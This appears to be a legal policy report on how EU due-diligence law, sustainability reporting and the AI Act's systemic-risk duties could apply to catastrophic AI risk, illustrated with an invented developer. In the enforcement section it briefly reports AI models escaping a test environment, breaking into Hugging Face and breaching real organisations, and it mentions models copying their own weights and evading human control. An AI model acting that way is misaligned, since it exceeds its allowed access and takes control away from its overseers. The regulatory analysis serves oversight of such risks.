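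The case for a duty is stronger in AI than in climate because fewer companies may be involved in causing the harm. The Paris court said that the vigilance law wasn't meant to make companies answer for warming caused by "all human activity on the planet since the industrial revolution". An AI developer could hardly rely on that reasoning, because one badly protected model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers could still use some of the defences raised in climate cases. Milieudefensie says Shell argues that other companies would sell the oil if it didn't (Duurzaam Ondernemen's *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*). A developer could similarly claim that a determined attacker would switch to a competitor's model. This defence has some force if an attacker uses a model to build a weapon, but almost none if the developer loses control of a model in its own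 laboratory.

The last difference is timing. Warming builds up over decades, so a company that misses its 2030 target can partly make up for it later, and a late court order still prevents some damage. An AI catastrophe could happen within weeks of a release, before the next yearly update of the company's plan. Litigation is even slower. Milieudefensie sued Shell in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and the Supreme Court has yet to rule.

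The precautionary principle may fit AI better than it fits climate change. The Hague Court of Appeal accepted the principle where the effects of an activity are uncertain, and uncertainty about effects is the central problem with advanced AI. A Dutch court that followed this reasoning could find that a developer has a duty to act before scientists agree about the danger. It would then have to decide what level of safety the duty requires, and would face the same obstacle as in the Shell case.

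### An AI risk plan in outline

Suppose the EU had copied Article 22 and applied it to the invented developer, which has a worldwide turnover of EUR 8 billion. The figures in this example are also invented.

| Article 22 | AI risk plan | Could the developer write it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim: a business compatible with 1.5 °C | Aim: a business compatible with a maximum tolerable chance of catastrophe | No, because nobody has agreed on a maximum |
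| Targets for 2030 and every five years to 2050 | Safeguards that each model must have before training, internal use or release, such as filters that withstand 500 hours of expert attack | Partly: it can set the test, but science can't show that passing it is enough |
| Actions, including changes to products | Removing dangerous training data, checking customers, withholding some capabilities | Yes |
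| Investment and funding | EUR 400 million a year for safety and security, or 5% of turnover | Yes |
| Role of the company's governing bodies | Named directors who can stop a release, and who receive test results directly | Yes |
| Update every 12 months | Update every 12 months and before each significantly more capable model | Yes |

Large developers would find much of this familiar, since the AI Act already requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

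AI has no equivalent yet of the 1.5 °C climate goal. Governments could agree on a maximum risk, such as a one in a million chance per developer per year, but they would also need a way to connect it to something a developer can measure. The 1.5 °C goal is useful because scientists can connect it, at least roughly, to tonnes of CO2 that a company can count. Without a similar connection for AI, a developer could declare itself below the limit and an authority would have no reliable way to contradict it.

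A plan without an agreed limit could still bind the developer to its own promises. De Jong expected the hardest climate cases to be those claiming that a company's targets were too low. A court can more easily decide whether a plan exists and whether the company has followed it. If the invented developer had promised 500 hours of expert testing but released a model after 50, a judge could see that it had broken its promise without knowing the probability of a pandemic.

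Developers might promise very little. De Jong suggests that a company may not lower the targets in its climate plan over time, which would partly address this problem. Applied to AI, the same rule would stop the developer from cutting its test to 100 hours when a competitor was about to launch, but it could also persuade a cautious board to promise only 100 hours in the first place. If authorities checked only the plan's adoption and design, as under Article 22, they might not find out that the developer had stopped testing after 50 hours until the model was on sale.

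## What sustainability reports reveal about AI risk

If a developer stopped testing a model after 50 hours, outsiders might find out only if it had to report on its testing. Under the CSRD, companies publish a sustainability statement every year in the management report that accompanies their accounts. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what the statement must contain. Their general part is *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS 1* (2026) by EFRAG, a Belgian association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards. It requires no particular behaviour from companies beyond reporting.

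### Who has to report, and when

Since the Omnibus cuts, an EU company must report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than EUR 450 million of turnover. These thresholds are still far below the CSDDD's, so a French developer with 2,000 employees and EUR 1 billion of turnover would have to publish reports but have no due-diligence duty under EU law. The first reports under the new thresholds cover the 2027 financial year and are due in 2028.

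The CSRD covers a non-EU group only if it has more than EUR 450 million of turnover in the EU in each of two consecutive years. The group must also have an EU subsidiary with more than EUR 200 million of turnover or, if it has no such subsidiary, an EU branch of that size, as Proskauer's *Next steps for non-EU groups in scope of the CSRD* (2026) explains. The invented developer, with EUR 2 billion of EU turnover, would meet both conditions if it sold through an Irish subsidiary. If it sold everything directly from California and had no EU branch, the CSRD would not cover it, but the CSDDD still would.

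According to EY (2026), the Irish subsidiary would have to publish information about the whole group, starting with the 2028 financial year. The first report should appear in 2029. If the American parent refuses to supply the information, the directive requires the subsidiary to publish what it has and state that the parent withheld the rest.

EFRAG has drafted a separate, narrower standard for these groups. Slaughter and May's *CSRD update EFRAG launches public consultation on reporting standards for non-EU* (2026) points out that this may be the only standard that applies to a non-EU parent with large EU sales if its subsidiaries fall below the thresholds for EU companies. AI developers are likely to be in this position, because an Irish sales company can take in billions with a few hundred staff. If the subsidiary had 1,500 employees, it would also have to report itself under the full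 standards, a year earlier than the group.

Under the draft standards described in EFRAG's *ESRS for Certain Non-EU Undertakings in Accordance with Article 40a* (2026), a non-EU group would report its effects on people and the environment but not the risks to its own finances. For every topic except climate, it could also limit its report to effects related to the EU. According to Linklaters' *EU CSRD* (2026), the consultation closed on 31 October 2026 and EFRAG's advice to the Commission is due by January 2027, so the rules could still change.

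The CSRD reports published so far are a poor guide to how the leading AI developers will describe catastrophic risk. They come mainly from large listed companies, banks and insurers in Europe, most of which use AI rather than develop the most capable models. The big American developers have not yet had to report on their whole groups.

### The simplified standards

The Omnibus I Directive gave the Commission six months to simplify the ESRS, and the Commission adopted the revised version on 3 July 2026, well before the deadline. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September (Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026)). The revised standards apply to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, though companies that already report may use them for 2026.

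The main change is a reduction in the information companies must report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) states that EFRAG's draft removed 61% of the mandatory datapoints, the individual items a company reports. EFRAG expected companies to save an average of 34% of their reporting costs over five years. Because the benefits to people who read the reports are hard to quantify, EFRAG assessed them mainly in words.

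The Commission then changed EFRAG's draft, under which a company was "not required" to report information that wasn't material, meaning important enough to include. The final text prohibits reporting such information, with a few exceptions. The Commission also narrowed the reporting of human rights incidents. Frank Bold's *Revised EU sustainability reporting standards adopted* complains that where the Commission overrode the technical advice, it seems to have listened to those who wanted less transparency, including on human rights, but accepts that the standards keep their core.

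For AI, the rules on materiality are more important than the number of datapoints. The standards' list of topics doesn't mention AI, so developers will largely decide what their reports say about it.

### Double materiality

Under the principle of double materiality, a company includes a topic in its report if the topic is material in either of two ways. Impact materiality concerns the company's effects on people and the environment, and financial materiality concerns the effects of sustainability matters on the company's finances.

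The two tests can produce different results for the same danger. In the earlier example, the developer's own expected loss from an early release was EUR 50 million, or about 0.6% of its worldwide turnover. The financial test combines likelihood with the size of the financial effect, so the developer could argue that the danger isn't financially material. An investor might reasonably disagree, since the possible loss is the whole company.

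The impact test gives the developer less discretion over what to report. A company normally weighs both the severity and the likelihood of a potential harm, but for a potential human rights harm, "the severity of the impact takes precedence over its likelihood". Scale, scope or irreversibility can each make a harm severe on its own, and a pandemic that kills 10 million people would be extreme on all three. The CSDDD's ranking rule does not put severity ahead of likelihood, so a developer might rank the pandemic low among the harms to address and still have to report it as material.

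EFRAG's rules also let a company take credit for a safeguard only if it is already in place and can reasonably be assumed to reduce the severity or likelihood of the harm. The invented developer couldn't call the pathogen risk immaterial on the grounds that it planned better filters for next year, or that it had filters its own testers regularly got past. As under the UN guide, it also couldn't offset the harm with its model's benefits.

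A company doesn't have to examine every possible harm. It focuses on areas where material effects are "deemed likely to arise", based on its business model, sector and activities. It may also work "top-down", deciding whether a whole topic is material without studying each danger separately. A developer that considered catastrophe far-fetched could use these rules to stop before assessing how severe it would be. That would be hard to defend if its own tests had shown signs of the danger, because the company must use the reasonable information it already has, including from its risk management.

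Finally, the company asks whether leaving the information out could reasonably be expected to influence its readers' decisions. Those readers include investors, lenders, business partners, trade unions and civil society groups, so a developer can't leave out a danger to the public just because its shareholders don't care about it.

### Where AI harm could appear

| Part of the standards | Example from an AI developer | Relevance to a catastrophe |
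|---|---|---|
| Own workforce, and workers in the value chain | Contractors who rate violent text and images all day | Slight |
| Affected communities | A data centre that strains a town's water supply | Possible, but the topics mainly suit identifiable groups |
| Consumers and end-users | A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm herself | Limited, because misuse is excluded |
| Business conduct | Protection for engineers who report dangerous test results; lobbying on AI law | Indirect |
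| Disclosures specific to the company | A model that helps novices with pathogens or escapes control | Strongest |

Disclosures about business conduct may be more useful than they look. Learning that a developer has no channel for whistleblowers, or that it lobbied against safety rules, gives readers some idea of how the company might handle a bad test result.

The standard on consumers covers the personal safety of people who use a company's products, but according to EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS S4* (2026), "misuse or unlawful use" of those products by consumers and end-users is outside its scope. The standard therefore doesn't cover a subscriber who gets an AI's help with a pathogen, or criminals who use one to plan a cyberattack. The people killed would also mostly not be the developer's customers, whose safety the standard is meant to cover.

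The exclusion applies only to the consumer standard, so the better reading is that a developer may still have to report on misuse. Under the general rules, a company's impacts include those connected with its products and services, and if no standard covers a material topic, the company "shall provide entity-specific disclosures". The general standard gives the example of a company whose business model creates impacts that match none of the listed topics. Selling a model that can explain how to grow a virus seems to be such a case. A developer could reply that the drafters wouldn't have excluded misuse from one standard only to require its disclosure under another, and no court has decided the question.

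Loss of control inside the company doesn't raise this problem. It involves no customer misuse and fits none of the listed topics, so a developer that considered it material would have to write its own disclosure covering governance, strategy, safeguards and any targets.

Two developers could write very different disclosures. One might report the hours of expert testing before each release, while the other only describes its commitment to safety. The EU once planned to add standards for particular sectors, but the Omnibus I Directive abolished those plans. A standard for software companies might have specified which tests developers should report and in what form. Without one, developers only have to consider whether their information is comparable with that of others in the sector.

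Companies that deploy AI may also be unable to get the safety information they want to report. Suppliers with up to 1,000 employees can refuse to provide information for a customer's CSRD report if it goes beyond the EU's voluntary standard for smaller companies. Suppose the German carmaker wants to report on the safety of a voice assistant it buys from a developer with 800 employees. The developer could decline to share its pathogen tests for the report. The European Parliament's text does not apply this limit to requests made for due diligence or the customer's own risk management, so the carmaker might get the tests through such a request.

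### Incidents and permitted omissions

If consumer safety is material, a company must also report human rights incidents connected with its consumers. It reports only those that are substantiated and verified, which under EFRAG's rules means a court, the OECD or an administrative authority has formally found that the incident happened. A pending lawsuit over a user's death wouldn't count, and neither would an incident the developer discovered and confirmed itself.

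The Commission made the change for clarity, and the rule protects companies from having to publish false accusations. But it works badly for rare disasters, where near misses are often the only warning. If a user almost succeeded in making a pathogen and the police never brought a case, the incident list would be empty. The developer might still have to describe the danger as a potential impact, but readers would have less reason to take it seriously.

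A company may also omit information that the standards otherwise require, on four grounds:

- publication would seriously prejudice its commercial position, in exceptional cases;
- the information is a trade secret, such as technical know-how;
- a government has classified it;
- other laws protect it, or publication would endanger someone's privacy or security, including the security of a company.

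The first ground has the strictest conditions. The omission must not prevent a fair and balanced understanding of the company's risks and impacts, and the company must have found that it can't publish the information in a less harmful form, such as a total. The company can't justify the omission by saying that competitors outside the EU don't have to report the same thing. The other grounds have fewer conditions, though the company must still make every reasonable effort to keep the disclosure as a whole relevant.

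The hypothetical developer could justifiably withhold the exact questions that got past its filter, because publishing them could help the next attacker. It would have a weaker reason to withhold the filter's 30% failure rate in tests. An embarrassing result isn't obviously the kind of know-how that trade-secret law exists to protect, even if the developer argues that disclosing it would drive customers away.

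The company must state each time it omits a datapoint on one of these grounds, so readers can at least see that something is missing. It must also reconsider the omission every year. Readers will find it harder to detect a decision that a whole topic is immaterial, especially when the topic isn't on the standard list and they don't expect to find it.

### What the auditor checks

An auditor must examine the statement and give "limited assurance". This normally means asking questions, checking some of the evidence and concluding that nothing suggests the statement is materially wrong. An audit of the accounts gives "reasonable assurance", which involves more testing and ends in a positive opinion that the accounts are right.

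The EU originally planned to consider reasonable assurance for sustainability statements. To avoid raising costs, Omnibus I dropped that plan. It also moved the Commission's deadline for adopting a common limited assurance standard from October 2026 to July 2027. The simplified ESRS were partly meant to reduce the risk that auditors would push companies to report unnecessary information.

For the invented developer, an auditor could check whether the people who wrote the statement had seen the pathogen tests and recorded why they considered the danger immaterial. This would make a careless omission harder. But the auditor wouldn't repeat the tests, and few audit firms could tell whether an estimate of one in 1,000 was sensible.

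### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Supporters of reporting laws expect companies to behave better when investors, customers and staff can see what they do. Some fields offer good evidence for this. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, studied a US rule that made listed mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. Although the records were already public elsewhere, safety citations and injuries each fell by more than a tenth compared with mines whose owners weren't covered.

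Carbon reporting had a similar effect in Britain. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that after British listed companies had to publish their emissions, they cut them by about 8% relative to other European companies. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies increased their social and environmental activities in response to the CSRD's predecessor, and began to do so before it took effect. This second result is weaker support than the fall in mine injuries, because more activity doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

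Several AI developers already publish the results of safety tests, and the mining study suggests that investors might pay more attention to them in an annual report. However, several years without an AI catastrophe are little evidence that the risk is low, whereas yearly figures can show whether mine injuries or carbon emissions are falling. Investors in a mine also lose money when accidents close it, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the developer's investors.

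Sustainability reports have a less reassuring record on rare disasters. In 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the mining company Vale, alleging that its sustainability reports had assured investors that all its dams were certified as stable before its dam at Brumadinho collapsed in 2019. Vale later paid about USD 56 million to settle. An outside firm had certified the dam, so there had been a kind of independent check. An AI developer's statement that its filters had passed expert testing could be just as wrong, and limited assurance might not reveal the error.

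Reporting could have more effect on directors than on investors. The directors of an EU company are collectively responsible for its management report, including the sustainability statement. If a board knew about the pathogen tests and approved a statement that left them out as immaterial, a court or a new board could later examine that decision. A cautious director might ask to see the test results before signing, which would bring the danger to the board's attention at least once a year. The CSRD would not require the board to delay a release, though.

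## How the AI Act's duties compare

The CSRD leaves the decision to release a model to the board, while the AI Act regulates that decision more directly through its rules on systemic risk.

### Which models the Act covers

Under the Act's definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on matters such as public health, public security and fundamental rights.

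Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control can all fit this definition. It applies whether a customer or a thief commits the final act, and nobody has to show an "abuse" of a listed right. The word "specific" could cause disputes. If people can already download an older model that gives equally good help with pathogens, a developer might argue that the danger isn't specific to the most advanced models.

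Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The Commission can designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

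The AI Act's duties don't depend on a developer's turnover or staff numbers. Mistral, which is too small for the CSDDD, has these duties for any model that meets the test. Offering a model as a free download also counts as placing it on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so DeepSeek couldn't avoid the duties by citing its lack of EU revenue.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

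- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

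### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code that explains how to comply. They published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
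- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model;
- large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to infrastructure or a concentration of power.

Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides each of the four risks into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. The framework describes the safeguards for each tier and how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose the invented developer's framework has a tier for models that give novices substantial help with pathogens, and requires models in that tier to have filters that withstand 500 hours of expert attack. If testers get past the new model's filters after 50 hours, the developer may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until the risk is acceptable.

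The CSDDD contains no such explicit rule on release. Under the Code, however, each developer decides which risks are acceptable, as long as it justifies its criteria and allows a safety margin. It must estimate both probability and severity, but may express them in words such as "unlikely" and "high". The Code therefore doesn't set the common maximum risk that a climate-style plan for AI would need. A developer could loosen a risk tier shortly before a launch, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

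The signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would stop being so. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can allow a signatory acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, so a model might be on sale for three weeks before officials see all the evidence. The signatory must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

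Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already passed an assessment or the developer searched early for evaluators and could not find any. This testing goes well beyond the limited assurance that an auditor gives a sustainability report. The evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days and, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards, so they can see what the model could do if someone removed its filters.

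The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm. They run from the moment the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

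Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require an incident report. Under the European reporting standards, a company reports a human rights incident only after a court or another body has confirmed it. The Code also treats near misses as a possible reason to revise the model report.

#### Who has signed

In August 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance were not on the list.

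Companies that haven't signed the code of practice must still comply with Article 55. They must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but it gives the Commission a detailed set of promises to check.

### Responsibility at the top

The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, including the board. A large developer can meet this requirement by giving four roles to different people:

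- a board committee, or a suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk;
- senior executives in charge of research or products manage the risk their work creates;
- another senior executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors them;
- an internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the system works.

The board must also oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

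The Code does much of what Article 26 of the 2022 proposal would have done, which was to require directors to set up and oversee due diligence. The proposal covered only directors of companies formed in the EU, but the Code also applies to how an American developer that signs it organises its board and management in California.

The Code also allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it has found the risk acceptable, and requires it to describe in the model report how it decided. If the hypothetical developer's chief executive wanted to launch despite the failed filter test, the company would have to explain to the AI Office in writing why the risk was acceptable. Under Article 25 of the proposal, by contrast, directors could have considered the danger of a pandemic and released the model anyway.

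But the Code creates no personal duty for directors. If the board approves a misleading justification, the Commission can fine the company, but the directors' liability depends on the law where the company is incorporated. In Delaware, directors who knowingly cause their company to break the law breach their duty to it, so the AI Act could indirectly increase their risk of liability. A director who honestly accepted a weak argument for releasing the model would probably not be liable.

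### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, the maximum is EUR 240 million, the same as under the CSDDD. For developers with less than EUR 500 million of turnover, including laboratories with no revenue, the maximum is EUR 15 million.

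Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He thinks having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name these developers. More than 30 other companies had to explain their training data and copyright policies. If the answers are inadequate, the AI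 Office can evaluate a model itself.

The requests followed a series of security incidents. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during badly configured security tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on the developers' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

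The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these powers yet, and its capacity to use them is uncertain. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts now supports the AI Office and the national authorities. When the Code appeared, the experts who had led work on its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

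### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act is less clear about models that a developer hasn't released. Its definition of a general-purpose model, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If the hypothetical developer lost control of an experimental model in California, it could argue that Article 55 never applied.

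The Commission interprets the exclusion narrowly. Under its FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act might therefore cover an unreleased model that maintains the developer's commercial service. The argument is weaker for a model that only helps American researchers design its successor, because the developer has offered nothing in the EU.

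Signatories of the Code promise more than this. They commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development, protecting unreleased weights, and isolating models to reduce the risk that one copies itself elsewhere. It is doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking these promises at a stage that the Act excludes. This uncertainty matters in practice because several of this summer's incidents happened during testing.

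### Which law prevails

From July 2029, a large developer will have duties under both the AI Act and the CSDDD. Under Article 1(3) of the CSDDD, if a provision of the directive conflicts with another EU legislative act that pursues the same objectives and has more extensive or more specific obligations, the other act prevails "to the extent of the conflict".

BIICL expects that companies may cite this rule to claim that complying with the AI Act is enough. Its main example is an AI system that selects job applicants. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk but does not require their providers to consult workers, while the CSDDD does require consultation. BIICL points out that, under recital 9, the AI Act complements existing EU law on matters such as fundamental rights and employment. It therefore thinks the CSDDD should arguably prevail on consultation, and it wants the Commission to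 clarify this.

The argument that the AI Act displaces due diligence has some force for models with systemic risk, because Article 55 is much more specific about testing and securing a model than anything in the CSDDD. Both laws aim to protect people's health, safety and rights, although the AI Act also aims to promote the use of AI.

The developer would struggle to find a conflict between the AI Act and due-diligence law. Suppose the AI Office accepts the developer's model report, and the Irish due-diligence authority then tells the developer to consult biosecurity experts. The developer can comply with both laws. Even an Irish order to delay the release by six months wouldn't make the developer break the AI Act, because the Act permits but doesn't require the release of a compliant model.

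A better argument for the developer is that the AI Act is meant to create a single market for AI. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the marketing of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. The Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If the Irish authority blocked a model that the Commission had accepted, while the German authority let a competitor release a similar one, the market would no longer have common rules. But an authority enforcing the CSDDD would be applying EU law too. The argument also hardly affects duties to consult people or remedy harm.

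The better reading is therefore that the two laws apply together. A due-diligence authority could sensibly accept the model report as evidence for the risks it covers and concentrate on what the AI Office hasn't examined. The Code isn't a legislative act, so it cannot displace the directive.

Article 1(3) of the CSDDD might even help the public where the two laws truly conflict. The CSDDD lets a company that can't address all harms at once postpone work on the less serious ones. If a developer relied on this to postpone work on a systemic risk, the stricter duty in Article 55 of the AI Act should prevail.

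Applying both laws creates a risk of double punishment. In *bpost* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct if the rules are clear, the authorities coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate. If both authorities imposed their maximum fine on the invented developer, it would pay EUR 480 million. The release in the earlier example, which brings in an extra EUR 200 million, would then lose money on average if the chance of both fines exceeded about 42%, compared with 83% for one fine.

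### The two laws side by side

| | AI Act: duties for systemic risk | CSDDD |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model as capable as the most advanced ones, on the EU market; presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Company size: over EUR 1.5 billion of turnover, in the EU for non-EU companies and worldwide for EU companies, which also need over 5,000 employees |
| Risks | Large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models; the Code names four | Abuses of protected human rights and breaches of listed environmental rules |
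| Internal use before release | Research and development excluded; other internal use partly covered | Covered as the company's own operations |
| Affected people's rights | No formal complaint about Article 55 and no right to compensation under the Act | Consultation, complaints, remedy from a company that caused the harm; national law decides on compensation |
| Supervisor | The Commission, through its AI Office | A national authority |
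| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover; orders and interim measures |
| Starting date | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 26 July 2029 |

### What a company-level duty would add

The CSDDD would add little to the testing of a frontier model sold in Europe. The AI Act already requires the developer to consider misuse by customers, which the CSDDD may not cover. The AI Office is also likely to understand test results better than an authority that mostly inspects supply chains.

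The CSDDD would be most useful for internal models, which it covers as part of the company's own operations, wherever the victims are. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals only in Australia might affect the EU market too little to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, but the resulting deaths would still be relevant under the CSDDD.

Due diligence would also cover less advanced models. A developer might conclude that an older model poses no risk "specific" to the frontier, yet find that criminals use it because its filters are weak. Due diligence is not limited to frontier risks, so it could still require the developer to examine its own decision to keep selling the model.

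The CSDDD would also give people at risk a formal role by letting those with evidence of a breach submit a substantiated concern. Help Net Security explains that the AI Office's complaints tool excludes breaches of Article 55. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and insiders can report problems anonymously, but a patient whose hospital fears an AI-assisted attack has no equivalent right.

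## How the law could be extended to advanced AI

Much of what the CSDDD could add to the AI Act depends on interpretations that a court might reject, such as the view that a customer's misuse can arise from a developer's own operations. The European Commission could clarify some of these points without new legislation, while other changes would need action by national parliaments or a new EU law. Changes that are easier to make would generally achieve less.

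### Commission guidelines

Article 19 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on due diligence after consulting member states, stakeholders and several EU agencies. Parliament doesn't vote on them. The guidelines on finding and ranking harm, and on the risk factors of particular products and services, are due by 26 July 2027. However, Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a set of guidelines in the first quarter of that year. Article 19 also calls for sector-specific guidance but sets no deadline for it, as National Law Review's *European Commission Opens Consultation on CS3D Implementation Guidelines* (2026) points out, so guidance for AI developers could take years.

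The Commission could state in its guidelines that a developer's own operations include training, testing and internally using a model, as well as choosing safeguards for customers. For the invented developer, including the first three would mostly confirm what the directive already says. Including the choice of safeguards would matter more, because the company would have to assess how subscribers might misuse its model. Covington expects the non-binding guidelines to shape what authorities and courts require. The EU's Court of Justice could still decide that the Commission had interpreted the directive too broadly.

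Allison-Hope and Pielemeier (2025) argue for this reading in *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You’ve Never Heard Of*. They say that a company's own operations include a product's design, its placing on the market and activities related to its use. They point out that the limits on the chain of activities apply only to business partners, and that the draft EU reporting standards defined consumers and end-users as individuals with no commercial purpose. Someone who uses a chatbot at home would therefore not be a business partner. The argument is stronger for a lone subscriber who wants a pathogen than for a company that signs a contract for the model. Allison-Hope and Pielemeier were writing before the Omnibus cuts, and about technology companies in general, not catastrophes.

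The Commission's consultation on the guidelines ran from 12 June to 14 August 2026, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU/Global* (2026). The questions about finding and ranking harm don't mention AI models, but one is about situations where severity or likelihood is particularly hard to assess, and that difficulty is the main problem with a rare catastrophe.

In its reply to the European Commission, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said that companies ranking harms should also consider factors such as their leverage, a genuine link with the EU market and "positive impact". The invented developer could then weigh its model's medical benefits against the chance of a pandemic. FIDH, in its reply, said companies should put irreparable harm first. This is closer to the directive, which makes irreversibility part of severity and doesn't mention benefits.

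The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2026) thinks the CSDDD now depends on this guidance for much of the detail that will decide whether it works. It wants the Commission to stay close to the UN principles. That would favour a broad view of product harm, since those principles cover customers.

#### The OECD's guidance on AI

The Commission could build on the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). Two OECD committees approved the guidance on 26 January and the OECD published it on 19 February, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It applies the OECD's six due-diligence steps, from adopting a policy to remedying harm, to companies that develop or use AI, and gives practical examples for each step. The OECD found that existing AI risk frameworks deal less fully with consulting people and remedying harm.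 These are also the main gaps in the AI Act that the CSDDD could fill.

The OECD's guidance is voluntary. *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the OECD's site, describes it as "internationally agreed" and "government-backed", but this doesn't create a legal duty. The guidance could still influence a judge deciding what a careful developer would do, much as non-binding guidelines influenced the Hague Court of Appeal in the Shell case.

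The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI may disappoint anyone who hopes to use it against catastrophic risk. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had campaigned for a stronger text, complains that the final version fails to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The network still considers the guidance useful because it treats AI as a matter for risk-based due diligence.

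### Adding treaties to the annex

Under Article 3(2), the Commission can amend the directive's annex by a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself after consulting national experts. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months, or four if either asks for more time. The Commission can add a treaty only if every member state has ratified it. The treaty must also fall within a right or rule that the annex already lists, or cover the same subject as one of the listed human rights treaties.

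The obvious candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no other ratifications, and none of the 21 signatories it lists is an EU member state.

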